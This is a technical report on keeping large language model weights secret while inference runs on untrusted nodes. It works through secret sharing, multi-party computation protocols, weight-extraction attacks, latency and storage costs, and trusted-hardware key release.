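Suppose an owner wants two nodes to hold the weight 7 without either of them learning it. To keep the numbers small, this example uses arithmetic modulo 101, so numbers wrap around to 0 after 100. The owner gives Node 1 a random number, 60, and gives Node 2 the number 48, because 60 + 48 = 108, which is 7 modulo 101. These two numbers are the weight's shares. Neither node learns anything about the weight from its own share, because 60 was chosen at random and each share is equally consistent with all 101 possible weights.

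In additive secret sharing, the owner picks random shares for all but one node and sets the last node's share so that all the shares add up to the weight. If even one share is missing, the others reveal nothing about the weight, however much computing power an attacker has.

Secret sharing requires every node to store a share of every weight, whereas plaintext sharding gives each node only some of the weights. A share is typically a 64-bit number, so a trillion-parameter model would take up 8 TB on each node. Compression wouldn't help because the shares are random.

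Secret sharing protects better against a thief who collects shares over time. Suppose two nodes hold 60 and 48 as shares of 7, modulo 101. They can refresh the shares by adding random numbers that cancel out, such as 17 and 84, which changes the shares to 77 and 31. A thief who copied the 60 before the change and the 31 after it has two unrelated numbers that retraining could not realign. But the nodes still have to delete their old shares. As with Unextractable Protocol Models, nothing forces them to, and an operator who kept the 48 could later sell it to the thief who has the 60.

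### Multiplying numbers that no node can see

To add two shared numbers, each node adds its own shares. Multiplication is harder. If the weight is w₁ + w₂ and the input is x₁ + x₂, their product includes the terms w₁x₂ and w₂x₁, and neither node has both factors of either term.

The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product c. Someone prepares the triple in advance and gives each node a share of all three numbers. Li, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *MPCFormer*, set out the procedure for two parties. Here it multiplies the weight 7 by the input 5:

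| | Node 1's share | Node 2's share | Secret value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 60 | 48 | 7 |
| Input | 90 | 16 | 5 |
| a | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| b | 70 | 61 | 30 |
| c = ab | 50 | 45 | 95 |

Each node subtracts its share of a from its share of the weight, and its share of b from its share of the input. Node 1 gets 49 and 20, and Node 2 gets 39 and 56. They send each other these results and add them up to get 88, which is the weight minus a, and 76, which is the input minus b. These totals reveal nothing about the weight or the input because a and b are random and secret.

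The weight is therefore a + 88 and the input is b + 76, so their product is

(a + 88)(b + 76) = c + 88b + 76a + 88 × 76.

Each node calculates its part from its own shares of a, b and c, and only Node 1 adds the last term:

Node 1: 50 + 88 × 70 + 76 × 11 + 88 × 76 = 13,734, which is 99 modulo 101.

Node 2: 45 + 88 × 61 + 76 × 9 = 6,097, which is 37 modulo 101.

Adding 99 and 37 gives 136, which is 35 modulo 101, or 7 × 5. In a real model, the nodes would keep the two numbers as shares of the result and use them in the next step instead of adding them together.

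The nodes need new random numbers for each new value they mask. If they also used a = 20 to mask another weight, 12, they would open 93, and the gap between 93 and 88 would show that this weight is 5 larger than the first. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) forbids such reuse in its own system for the same reason.

Whoever supplies the triples might also learn the weights. *CrypTen* (Knott, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021) uses a trusted third party to supply them. If that supplier remembers that a is 20 and just one node passes on the 88, the supplier can work out that the weight is 7. The nodes can avoid this by using further cryptography to generate the triples among themselves, but that takes more work.

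A model owner could also supply the triples, since it already knows the weights. The nodes would need new triples for every query, so the owner could stop the service by withholding them, unless the nodes agreed to make their own. If the owner also split the prompts into shares and reassembled the answers, it could filter and log both on its own machines.

### One layer, step by step

Running a calculation on shares in this way is called multi-party computation (MPC). Its speed depends largely on the number of rounds, which are exchanges of messages that the parties must complete before any of them can continue. In the system that Li and colleagues used for MPCFormer, an addition takes no rounds, a multiplication takes one and a comparison of two numbers takes seven. Operations that don't depend on each other can share a round, so a million multiplications done in parallel take one round,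 while ten done in sequence take ten.

**Matrix products.** Most of the arithmetic in a layer is multiplying activations by weight matrices. The attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, also multiplies activations by each other. The multiplications within one matrix product are independent, so the nodes can do the whole product in one round by using a triple made of matrices instead of single numbers.

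Secret sharing needs whole numbers, so the software multiplies every fraction by a fixed scale and rounds the result. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) uses a scale of 4,096, which turns 0.5 into 2,048 and 0.25 into 1,024. Their product, 2,097,152, is 0.125 scaled up twice, so the nodes have to rescale it by dividing by 4,096.

The parties can't each divide their own share. Halving 60 and 48 gives 30 and 24, which add up to 54 instead of about half of 7, because the sum of the original shares wrapped around at 101. CrypTen and many other systems use a quick method in which each party rounds its own share, with adjustments that make large errors rare. Gupta and colleagues cite later research showing that this method is insecure, so in Sigma the parties rescale together. This takes one round of communication if they know the number is well within its allowed range, and three otherwise.

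**Softmax.** The attention step gives each earlier token a score, and softmax turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to 1. For scores x₁ to xₙ, of which the largest is m, the fraction for token i is

e^(xᵢ − m) / (e^(x₁ − m) + … + e^(xₙ − m)).

To find m, the largest score, the nodes compare scores in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. Sigma takes two rounds of communication per stage, so a text of 2,048 tokens, which needs eleven stages, takes 22 rounds. Comparisons are awkward because the sign of a shared number depends on its highest digit, which a carry from the lowest digits of the shares can change. In Knott and colleagues' method, the parties convert their shares into bits and add them with a circuit that tracks the carries.

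The nodes then have to build the exponentials out of multiplications. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) approximates e^x by (1 + x/32)^32, which takes five successive squarings, and sets the result to zero when x is below −14. Finally, every exponential has to be divided by their sum. Division is slow too, so PUMA calculates the reciprocal of the sum once and multiplies all the exponentials by it.

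Normalization keeps the activations in a steady range by subtracting their mean and dividing by a measure of their spread. Computing the mean takes only additions, and computing the spread takes one set of squarings. The slow part is the inverse square root, which the nodes have to approximate in several steps or look up in a table without revealing which entry they read. Sigma uses a table with 8,192 entries.

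The **activation function** is a curve that the model applies to each number separately. One common choice, GeLU, is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input x itself for large positive ones. PUMA uses zero below −4, x above 3, and two polynomials in between. The nodes would learn something about the activation if they knew which piece applied, so they calculate all the pieces and multiply each by a secret 0 or 1. Sigma starts from a simpler function and corrects it with a 256-entry table, which takes five rounds in its GPU version.

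Matrix products take up most of the time in ordinary inference, but they are the easy part of secret-shared inference. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which the other steps account for 75% to 90% of the delay.

### Why the activations must stay secret too

Some systems speed up inference by revealing the activations before each slow step, but the weights can be worked out from those activations. These systems do the slow step in the ordinary way, then secret-share the results again. Even softmax then takes only two rounds, and inference runs tens of times faster.

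Suppose one output of a matrix product is u times the first input plus v times the second, where u and v are secret weights. A node sees that inputs of 1 and 2 give 8, and that inputs of 3 and 1 give 9. It now has two equations,

u + 2v = 8 and 3u + v = 9,

and the only solution is u = 2 and v = 3. If the list of activations has 2,048 numbers, the node needs 2,048 independent examples. Each token provides one, and the same examples work for every output of the matrix. A few pages of text could therefore be enough to expose a whole matrix to a node that sees both its inputs and its outputs.

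Several research groups tried to keep the shortcut by shuffling the activations before revealing them. Even a list of 100 numbers has more than 10^157 possible orders, too many for an attacker to guess the right one. But Li and colleagues showed in 2026 that if two lists of activations are almost identical, an attacker can put them in the same order without guessing, by matching each number in one list with the closest number in the other. A customer can't change a prompt by a tiny amount, because prompts consist of whole tokens, but the small random errors in some secure rescaling methods provide the variation the attack needs.

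Once enough lists are in the same order, the attacker solves the equations as before. The recovered matrix has its rows and columns in a shuffled order, but it still does the same calculation. The attack worked on two small models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, with about a dollar's worth of queries. A frontier model would take more queries, but there is no obvious reason the method would stop working.

The attacker in this experiment was a customer, because these systems reveal the shuffled activations to the customer. A node that saw these activations would be just as dangerous, since its operator can sign up as a customer and choose the prompts.

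Someone has to see the model's final answer, and that answer can leak weights too. If the nodes reveal a score for every possible next token, a customer can reconstruct the model's last matrix, as Carlini and colleagues did with OpenAI's models. It is safer for the nodes to choose the next token while the scores are still in shares and reveal only that token. Dong and colleagues state that PUMA doesn't protect against attacks based on the model's answers.

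MPC doesn't usually hide the model's architecture either. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026), which reviews 62 systems, notes that the nodes have to know the size of each matrix and the order of the steps. An owner who regards its architecture as a trade secret would have to reveal it to the nodes.

### How many parties have to stay honest

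Most of these protocols assume the parties are semi-honest, meaning they follow the instructions correctly but try to learn what they can from the messages they see. Even then, the weights are safe only if few enough parties pool what they know.

With two parties, they can recover the weights only by colluding. Sigma and similar systems also need a dealer to prepare random numbers in advance, and the dealer must not collude with either party.

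PUMA uses three parties and doesn't need triples. It splits each secret into three shares and gives every party two of them. Multiplying two secrets means adding up nine products of shares, and each party can calculate three of them from the shares it holds. Each party then masks the sum of its three products and sends it to a neighbour, which takes one round. Any two parties hold all three shares between them, so PUMA is secure only if no two parties collude, an assumption known as an honest majority.

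CrypTen works with any number of parties. Knott and colleagues prove that, as long as every party follows the protocol, all but one of them can pool everything they have seen and still learn nothing they shouldn't.

| Protocol | Who can recover the weights | What happens if one party goes offline |
|---|---|---|
| Two-party | Both together, or sometimes one party and the dealer | The calculation stops |
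| Three-party, honest majority | Any two | The other two still hold every share and can bring in a replacement |
| All-but-one, with ten parties | Only all ten, or sometimes one party and the triple supplier | The calculation stops |

In theory, the all-but-one protocol seems best for an owner who distrusts the operators, but a group of ten stops whenever any node leaves, and nodes on open networks leave often. The owner could keep several groups running, each with its own independent set of shares. Shares from different groups don't fit together, so a thief couldn't combine them across groups, as they could with spare copies in plaintext sharding. Each extra group would still give the thief another chance to find one whose ten operators are all willing to hand over their shares. How likely that is depends on who the operators are and what they earn.

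### Catching parties that cheat

An anonymous operator may break the protocol, which cryptographers call malicious behavior, and few systems for language models protect against it. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 assume semi-honest parties, four protect against malicious ones, and three don't make their assumption clear.

In the worked example, Node 2 could report 38 instead of 37. The result would then be 36 instead of 35, and Node 1 could not detect the error. A cheating operator could spoil answers this way or, with more skill, steer them.

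Cheating can also reveal weights. Suppose Node 2 sends 57 instead of 56 when the nodes mask the input. Both nodes then use 77 instead of 76, which has the same effect as raising the input from 5 to 6. The result is 42 instead of 35, and anyone who sees both results can subtract them to find the weight, 7.

The model's intermediate results stay in shares, so a cheating operator wouldn't see them directly. But an operator who was also a customer could send false data to change an activation in any layer and see how the final answer changed, while ordinary customers can change only their prompts. This is more dangerous than the example in the survey *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), where a party refuses to send data, which stops the calculation but leaks nothing.

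The standard defence for all-but-one protocols is to give every secret value an authentication code. The code is the value multiplied by a secret key, and the nodes hold only shares of the key and the code. Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 101 and the key is 13, with shares 40 and 74. The code for the result 35 is 13 × 35 = 455, which reduces to 51, and its shares might be 20 and 31.

To check an opened result, each node multiplies it by its share of the key and subtracts its share of the code. If the result is correct, the nodes' answers add up to zero. For the correct result, 35, Node 1 gets 67 and Node 2 gets 34, which add up to 101, or zero modulo 101. If Node 2 has changed the result to 36, they get 6 and 7, and the nonzero sum of 13 exposes the change. Both nodes must commit to their answers before revealing them, so neither can choose its answer after seeing the other's.

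To avoid detection, Node 2 would have to change its answer by exactly the value of the key, which it doesn't have. A guess has one chance in 101 of being right. With a 64-bit prime in place of 101, the chance is about one in 18 billion billion.

The owner would create the codes for the weights when it shared them out. The triples have codes too, so the nodes can calculate a valid code for each new result. The codes would work for secret weights, unlike the fingerprints used by Chutes and engy, because they tie an answer to whatever weights the owner shared, and nobody else has to see those weights.

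The codes don't stop operators from copying and selling their shares. In the basic version, they show that somebody cheated but not who, which makes it hard to fine the culprit. They also confirm only that the nodes did the agreed calculation, including any approximations. According to Das and colleagues, 40 of the 62 systems approximate parts of the model and 14 modify it. The approximations can be very good. PUMA's scores on language tests were within 0.011 of the original models' scores. An owner would still have to repeat its safety tests on the approximated version.

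Protection against cheating needn't make a system much slower. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) built Mosformer, a three-party system that withstands malicious parties, and ran it on BERT and GPT-2. Excluding preparatory work, it was about as fast as leading semi-honest systems, and sometimes faster. Both models are far smaller than frontier models, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence about performance at that scale.

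Checking a server's answers is easier if the weights don't have to be secret. *Maverick* (2026), which is designed for open models, lets a phone hand most of a model's work to an untrusted server and check the results, with almost no extra work for the server. It hides only the user's prompt.

### Who holds the weights in published systems

Das and colleagues count 49 of their 62 systems as protecting both the user's input and the model's weights. In this field, protecting the weights usually means hiding them from the customer. In many of these systems, the owner is one of the computing parties and can see the whole model. But an owner using an outside network needs the weights hidden from every machine that does the computing.

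*SecureML* (Mohassel and Zhang, 2017), an early paper in the field, had data owners split their private data between two servers that don't collude. The servers then trained small models on the shares, and the owners didn't have to take part. SecureML was designed to protect training data, but a model owner could split weights between two servers in the same way.

Facebook's CrypTen (2021) made these methods available to programmers who know ordinary machine-learning software but not cryptography. It can keep both the model and the data in shares. In its standard set-up, the model's supplier is also one of the computing parties, but the mathematics would also work if an outsider dealt the shares.

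MPCFormer moved further from outside hosting. Its two parties are the user and the company that provides the model. To save rounds, Li and colleagues replaced softmax with a formula that needs no exponentials or comparisons,

(xᵢ + c)² / ((x₁ + c)² + … + (xₙ + c)²),

where c is a constant. They then retrained the altered model to imitate the original. On one set of language tests it kept 97% of the original's performance. A frontier model's owner would have to repeat this retraining and accept a somewhat different model at the end.

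In PUMA, the model owner sends shares of the weights to three computing parties, and the customer sends them shares of the prompt. No single computing party can read the weights or the prompt from its shares. The owner may act as one of the three parties but doesn't have to. PUMA needs no retraining, and with LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, it produced the same tokens as ordinary inference.

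Sigma reached 13 billion parameters in 2024, but its two parties were the model's provider and the customer. Its main technique is function secret sharing, which splits a function instead of a number. For a comparison operation, for example, a trusted dealer gives each party a key. The parties add a random mask to the secret number and reveal the result to each other. Each then applies its key to the masked number, without further messages, to get a share of the answer. This saves many rounds of communication, but each key works only once, so the dealer must supply a very large number of them.

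In 2026, Ma and colleagues made Sigma's approach faster with FuseFSS, which runs on two servers that don't collude. It treats the weights as public by default, but they say it can be combined with matrix products on secret-shared weights, which would hide the model from both servers.

Two other systems hide which part of a model, or which model, handles a query. In *SecMoE* (2026), the server owns the weights of a mixture-of-experts model. The choice of experts (groups of weights) for a token could reveal something about the prompt, so the protocol hides it from the server. It selects the experts before the main calculation, which avoids running every expert for every token. *SecureRouter* (2026) secretly chooses a suitable model for each query from an encrypted pool, and splits its secrets between the user and the model's provider.

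| System | Who does the computing | Are the weights hidden from all of them? |
|---|---|---|
| CrypTen | Any number of parties, normally including the owner | Only if the owner deals the shares from outside |
| MPCFormer | The user and the model's provider | No |
| PUMA | Three parties | Yes, if the owner isn't one of them |
| Sigma | The customer and the model's provider | No |
| FuseFSS | Two servers | Not by default, but it could be extended |
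| SecMoE | The customer and the server that owns the weights | No |
| SecureRouter | The user and the model's provider | No |

The systems marked "no" let a company answer users' questions without reading them. But the company still runs the model on its own machines, so these systems don't use a decentralized network. A stranger who ran the model in the company's place would get the weights.

Adapting such a system for outside hosting means secret-sharing the weights as well, which makes the computation harder. A party that knows a weight can multiply its share of an activation by it without sending any messages, but two parties that each hold only a share of the weight need a multiplication triple or something similar to compute the product. Speeds reported for systems in which the owner takes part are therefore likely to be too optimistic for a network of strangers.

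Sigma's 13-billion-parameter model is still the largest ordinary model that any of the 62 systems has run with full cryptographic protection. Among the systems in the table that don't need the owner to take part in the computation, PUMA ran the largest model, at 7 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 400 times as many. PUMA's three servers were also only 0.1 milliseconds apart, whereas strangers' machines on the internet are often tens or hundreds of times further apart, and every round of communication has to cross that distance.

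## What secret-shared inference costs across the internet

Ma and colleagues estimate how long secret-shared inference would take on a given network by adding up computing, data transfer and waiting:

time = computation + 2 × data / bandwidth + rounds × RTT

Data is the amount each party sends, doubled because each party also receives the same amount. RTT is the round-trip time between the parties. For a single query over the internet, the last term is often the largest.

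Suppose a model has 80 layers and each layer takes 100 rounds, so every token takes 8,000 rounds.

| RTT | Where the parties might be | Waiting time per token |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | Different countries | 400 seconds |
| 1 ms | The same city | 8 seconds |
| 10 microseconds | The same building | 0.08 seconds |

These times leave out data transfer and computation, and faster GPUs wouldn't shorten them. Even if cryptographers reduced MPC to one round per layer, network delays of 50 ms per round would still add up to 4 seconds per token. Splitting the model in plaintext across eight nodes, with 50 ms for each hop, would add only about 0.4 seconds per token.

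A hundred rounds per layer is a realistic figure. Ma and colleagues' projections for BERT, a small language model from 2018, imply about 93 rounds per layer for FuseFSS. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) compared several systems on the same hardware, and its timings imply roughly 40 rounds per layer for Sigma and 210 for an improved version of CrypTen. Researchers count rounds differently, so these estimates could easily be off by a factor of two.

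To keep up with a reader, a chatbot has to produce a token every 0.2 seconds. At 8,000 rounds per token, that leaves 25 microseconds per round trip. Light in optical fibre travels about 5 km in that time, so the parties could be at most 2.5 km apart, even with equipment that added no delay.

Putting the parties that close together weakens the reason for having several of them. Huang and colleagues treat long-distance networks as the normal case for MPC, because it is hard to guarantee that servers in one place, perhaps under one provider, won't collude. Independent companies could rent neighbouring racks in the same building, which might be fast enough. But the building's owner could access all the machines, and the setup would be very different from a network of strangers.

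Transferring data can also take longer than waiting on network latency. *PermLLM* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) timed MPCFormer on a single layer as wide as those in LLaMA-7B, which took 53 rounds and about 3 GB of traffic. With 10 ms latency and 1 Gbit/s bandwidth, that works out to 0.5 seconds of waiting, 25 seconds of data transfer and 1.4 seconds of computing, close to the measured 26 seconds.

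MPCFormer sends so much data because its software masks every weight again for each multiplication. With a trillion weights at 8 bytes each, every party would send 8 TB per token, which takes about 18 hours at 1 Gbit/s. PermLLM masks each fixed weight once and then masks only the inputs, which change. This doesn't break the rule against reusing random numbers, because the nodes never use the same mask for two different weights. Any network hosting a large secret model would need to do something similar.

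### Measured speeds

PUMA was the first system to run a 7-billion-parameter model under MPC. In 2023, Dong and colleagues gave its speed as about five minutes per token. In their most detailed test, LLaMA-7B took 200 seconds to produce one token from an eight-token prompt and another 164 seconds for the second. The servers were so close together that moving the data took less than a second, so nearly all the time was spent on computation, which PUMA ran on CPUs without GPUs.

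GPUs have since made the computing much faster. Sigma took 38 seconds for its 13-billion-parameter model, and FuseFSS ran LLaMA-7B on a 16-token prompt in 5.6 seconds. That is about 36 times faster than PUMA, but FuseFSS treats the weights as public by default, and its time excludes preprocessing, the work the parties do before a query arrives.

Huang and colleagues estimated how the distance between the parties affects inference time. They measured the computation time for BERT-Base, which has 110 million parameters, on a 128-token text, and estimated the network time from the number of rounds and the size of the messages. All times are in seconds.

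| RTT and bandwidth | Sigma | Sigma with preprocessing | CrypTen | CrypTen with preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 ms, 1 GB/s | 2.3 | 24 | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| 70 ms, 50 GB/s | 33 | 38 | 182 | 183 |
| 70 ms, 1 GB/s | 34 | 55 | 186 | 187 |
| 70 ms, 70 MB/s | 47 | 301 | 232 | 243 |

With 70 ms of latency between the parties, increasing the bandwidth 50-fold cuts Sigma's 34-second inference time by one second, not counting preprocessing. Moving the parties into the same room cuts it by more than 31 seconds.

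Larger models are slower still. Li, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes*, ran Vicuna-7B on a simulated network with an 80 ms round trip. Each layer took about 20 seconds, so a full pass through the model's 32 layers would take around 11 minutes.

PermLLM seems to be an exception. It generated a token about every 3 seconds with the 6-billion-parameter model ChatGLM-6B on a simulated 10 ms network, and about every 7 seconds at 20 ms with a tenth of the bandwidth. It needs only 20 rounds per layer because it shuffles the activations and shows them to the user, the shortcut that later research broke on small models. Zheng and colleagues call its security assumption non-standard, and Nillion's *Fission*, a page about a competing system, links to code for attacking PermLLM. Its speed therefore shouldn't count as evidence that secure inference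 can be fast.

The table gives the main results for models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. Times are for one pass through the model, which normally produces one token.

| System and model | Computing parties | Hardware | Network | Tokens processed | Time | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues: PUMA, LLaMA-7B | 3 | Cloud servers, no GPUs | Local, 0.1 ms | 8 | 200 s | 1.8 GB |
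| Zheng and colleagues: PermLLM, ChatGLM-6B | 2, plus a helper | Server with 3 L20 GPUs | Simulated, 10 ms, 1 Gbit/s | 1, after a prompt of 6 to 62 | About 3 s | About 20 MB |
| Li and colleagues: Vicuna-7B | 2 | Servers, 64 virtual processors each | Simulated, 80 ms, 400 Mbit/s | 4 | About 650 s, from one layer | Not given |
| *SecMoE*: Switch-Base, 128 experts | 2 | Servers, 64 virtual processors each | Simulated, 4 ms, 400 Mbit/s | 8 | 884 s, with preprocessing | 2.9 GB |
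| Ma and colleagues: FuseFSS, LLaMA-7B | 2, plus a dealer | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU per party | Local | 16 | 5.6 s, without preprocessing | 69 GB of keys |

PUMA is the only system in the table that, as tested, can hide the weights from every party doing the computing. All the long-distance figures come from simulated delays, so they leave out the congestion, lost messages and dropouts of a real network of home computers.

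These systems also have only two or three computing parties, while an owner worried about collusion might want ten. *Federated Inference* (2026) reports that CrypTen's running time rose from under a second with two parties to several seconds with five, even on small models and with no network delay. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) describes tests with 11 to 63 parties and a simulated network delay of 40 ms, but it used only 11 cloud servers, so some parties must have shared a server in the larger tests.

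No published result comes close to a frontier model. *From Models to Services*, a November 2026 survey, finds that most tests stop at models the size of BERT and that cryptographic inference is still orders of magnitude slower than ordinary inference. Kimi K3 has about 25,000 times as many parameters as BERT-Base. Network delays would grow by far less than that, because the number of communication rounds depends mainly on the number of layers, but computation and storage would grow enormously.

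### Work done before the query arrives

Sigma and FuseFSS are fast partly because a dealer prepares large one-time keys in advance. For LLaMA-7B with a 16-token prompt, FuseFSS uses 69 GB of keys, which would take over nine minutes to send at 1 Gbit/s. With a 64-token prompt, it uses 134 GB.

Generating keys in advance works well if the service has quiet periods. If queries keep arriving, the stored keys run out and customers have to wait for new ones. In Huang and colleagues' tests with a small image classifier, Sigma's predecessor Orca could answer about six queries a second from stored keys, but only 0.4 a second once they ran out. CrypTen needs much less preprocessing, and on a network with 70 ms latency and 70 MB/s bandwidth it is faster than Sigma when preprocessing time is included for both.

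The amount of preprocessing is also a problem for owners who want to supply the random numbers themselves so that they can cut off the service. To make a Beaver triple for a matrix product, the owner has to multiply a random matrix the size of the weight matrix by a random input, which takes as much multiplication as running the layer normally. Doing this for every token would take about as much computing power as answering the query directly, so outsourcing would save the owner very little.

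FuseFSS's keys have the same problem. A GPU takes 3.9 seconds to generate them for that 16-token prompt, but would take a small fraction of a second to run ordinary inference. The owner could hire someone else as the dealer, but would then have to trust the dealer not to collude with a node. PUMA needs no triples, but any two of its parties can together recover the weights.

### Storing the shares

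Each party in PUMA's scheme holds two sets of 64-bit shares. For a trillion-parameter model, each set takes 8 TB, so a party would need 16 TB, or 500 GPUs with 32 GB of memory each. The three parties together would need 1,500 GPUs to hold the shares alone, and more memory for attention caches.

Smaller numbers would help a lot if the calculation could use them:

| Bits per share | Storage per party, two shares | 32 GB GPUs per party |
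|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 TB | 500 |
| 32 | 8 TB | 250 |
| 16 | 4 TB | 125 |
| 8 | 2 TB | 63 |

The ordinary model at 4 bits per weight would take 0.5 TB and fit on 16 such GPUs. Shares can't shrink that far because they need room for the results of multiplications. PUMA uses 18 bits for the fractional part of each number. Multiplying two such numbers gives 36 fractional bits before rescaling, which is too many for a 32-bit share. A system with less precision could use 32-bit shares, but the owner would have to check that the model still worked properly.

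The parties could store small shares and enlarge them before each calculation, but they would have to communicate to correct for wrap-around. Doing this for a trillion weights on every token would use up much of the saving.

A party could also regenerate some of its shares from a short random seed as needed, which would save memory but take more computation. At least one share of each weight can't come from a seed, because the shares have to add up to the weight.

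Keeping the shares on disk is cheaper but very slow. If a model uses all its weights, every pass requires reading all 16 TB, which takes 27 minutes at 10 GB/s.

For Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, two 64-bit shares come to about 45 TB. Each party would need 467 of the 96 GB cards that Private Chutes rents, while the ordinary 4-bit model would fit on fifteen. Each party would therefore have to be either a data centre operator or a team of smaller operators. A team would add network hops inside the party and give more people access to its shares.

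### Hiding which experts run

The main advantage of mixture-of-experts models is that each token uses only a few of the experts. MPC loses this advantage if it hides the choice of experts by running all of them. For a model with 256 experts per layer that uses 8 for each token, this requires 32 times as much expert computation.

Letting the nodes see which experts are chosen would avoid the extra work but leak information about customers' prompts. *MoEcho* (2025) describes how an attacker can learn about a user's input from how heavily each expert is loaded, because a busy expert takes longer or uses more of the hardware. An owner who cared only about the weights might accept this, since a list of chosen experts probably reveals little about their weights. But the network could no longer promise customers that their prompts were private.

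To hide which expert is chosen without running every expert, the server in *SecMoE* multiplies each expert's weights by an encrypted 1 or 0 and adds up the results. This gives it an encrypted copy of the chosen expert, and it runs only that copy. On a small model over a simulated 4 ms network, going from 32 to 128 experts raised the time from 3.0 to 3.7 minutes. With BumbleBee, an earlier system that runs every expert, the time rose from 4.2 to 13.9 minutes. A test with 256 experts ran out of memory.

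This works because the server has the full weights, so it can build the copy without sending them. Outside hosts would hold only shares, so they would have to exchange a message for every weight in an expert to build a secret-shared copy of it. For a model with 80 layers, 8 active experts per layer and 40 million weights per expert, each party would send about 205 GB per token at 8 bytes per weight. That would take 27 minutes at 1 Gbit/s. Running all 256 experts might well be quicker over the internet, despite the extra computing, because the parties would exchange only activations.

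### Answering many queries at once

Batching, which means processing many queries together, greatly increases MPC's throughput but doesn't return any answer sooner. All the queries in a batch can share the same communication rounds, so the parties wait for each round once per batch instead of once per query. In Huang and colleagues' tests of CrypTen at 70 ms of network latency, a batch of 128 raised BERT-Base's throughput 51-fold, but the batch took over seven minutes, compared with three minutes for a single query.

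The 51-fold gain also depended on a 50 GB/s connection, far beyond what home users have. At 70 MB/s the gain was less than fivefold, because 128 queries need 128 times as much data as one and the connection filled up. Like batching, running several groups of nodes side by side lets the network serve more customers but doesn't shorten the wait for each answer.

### Getting several tokens from one pass

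Speculative decoding reduces the wait for each customer. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. This works well with MPC because the number of communication rounds hardly depends on how many tokens are processed together. In Li and colleagues' measurements on a 3-billion-parameter model, a layer took only 1.2 times as long for eight tokens as for one, and 1.5 times as long for sixteen.

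A public model, trained to imitate the private one, made the guesses. The private model accepted between 52% and 84% of them, and generation was 2.1 to 6.0 times faster than with one token per pass. If Vicuna-7B accepted guesses at a rate of 65%, making eight guesses per pass would produce about 2.8 tokens on average. At 80 ms of latency, each token would still take more than four minutes.

The method would need changes before an owner could use it on outside nodes. When the private model rejects a guess, the customer receives its probabilities for every possible next token, which can expose the model's last matrix. The owner would also give out a small imitation of its model. It could keep the small model private and have the nodes choose tokens while the probabilities are still secret-shared, but that would take more rounds of communication.

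Speculative decoding wouldn't make MPC more competitive with plaintext networks, which can use similar techniques. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reports one to five tokens per trip across an unencrypted network.

### Redesigning the model

Owners can also change the model so that it needs fewer slow steps. *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (2026) cites measurements of BERT in which softmax took 67.8% of the time under MPC and GeLU took 18.6%. It replaces both with versions based on ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Softmax becomes

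ReLU(xᵢ) / (ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(xₙ)),

which needs no exponentials. If the new steps cost nothing at all, inference would be about seven times faster. In practice they still need comparisons and a division.

The matrix products are harder to avoid. *LRD-MPC* (2026) replaces a large matrix with two thin ones. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has nearly 17 million weights, while two 4,096 by 512 matrices have about 4 million in total. But the parties must then compute two products in sequence and rescale after each, and the extra communication offsets some of the saving.

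*SecureRouter* chooses a model for each query. This can speed up easy questions by sending them to a smaller model, but it doesn't help a customer who needs the largest one.

*EncFormer* (2026), which combines secret sharing with homomorphic encryption, reports 7 interactive rounds per layer, compared with 18 for BOLT and 30 for BLB, two earlier systems. These counts seem to treat each comparison operation as one round, although it can take several exchanges of messages. Taken at face value, 7 rounds in each of 80 layers would mean 28 seconds of waiting per token at 50 ms per round. The best speed-up from speculative decoding would cut that to just under 5 seconds.

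That estimate is very optimistic, because it leaves out computing and data transfer and assumes that the two improvements combine perfectly. Even so, a 500-token answer would take about 40 minutes, which is more than 20 times too slow for a chatbot.

### Overnight jobs

Some customers are willing to wait overnight for an answer. At 400 seconds per token, eight hours is enough for 72 tokens, or about 50 words. With batching, the network could generate thousands of such answers in the same night if it had enough bandwidth.

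The best jobs for secret-shared inference would be those with very short answers, such as sorting a million customer complaints into categories. The model reads the whole prompt in one pass, so a one-word answer needs only one or two passes. Long documents would still require sending a lot of data. When Ma and colleagues made the input to BERT-Base 16 times longer, from 32 tokens to 512, the data sent rose 35-fold.

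MPC is too slow for longer work. Frontier models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer a hard question, and 10,000 tokens at 400 seconds each would take 46 days. The jobs for which MPC would be fast enough are therefore mostly simple ones, which a much cheaper open-weight model could probably do well enough.

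## Secure hardware, homomorphic encryption and scrambled weights

Chutes, Cocoon and Phala already run open models in a kind of secure hardware called a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE avoids the rounds of messages that make MPC slow, because one machine decrypts the weights and runs the model normally. Even the operating system can't read a TEE's memory, and the hardware turns off the debugging tools that might show what the program is doing.

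### How the owner releases the key

The model owner has to send a decryption key to a machine it has never seen. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design for this. (Pattern Labs is an AI security company, now called Irregular.) The main steps are:

1. The owner encrypts the weights and sends the encrypted file to the node. The decryption key stays on a key server.
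2. The node starts an agreed program inside the TEE, and the hardware computes a short fingerprint of the program and the software beneath it.
3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a document containing the fingerprint and the temporary public key. This is called attestation.
4. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program. If both are right, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
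5. The program uses its private key to recover the weights' key, then decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

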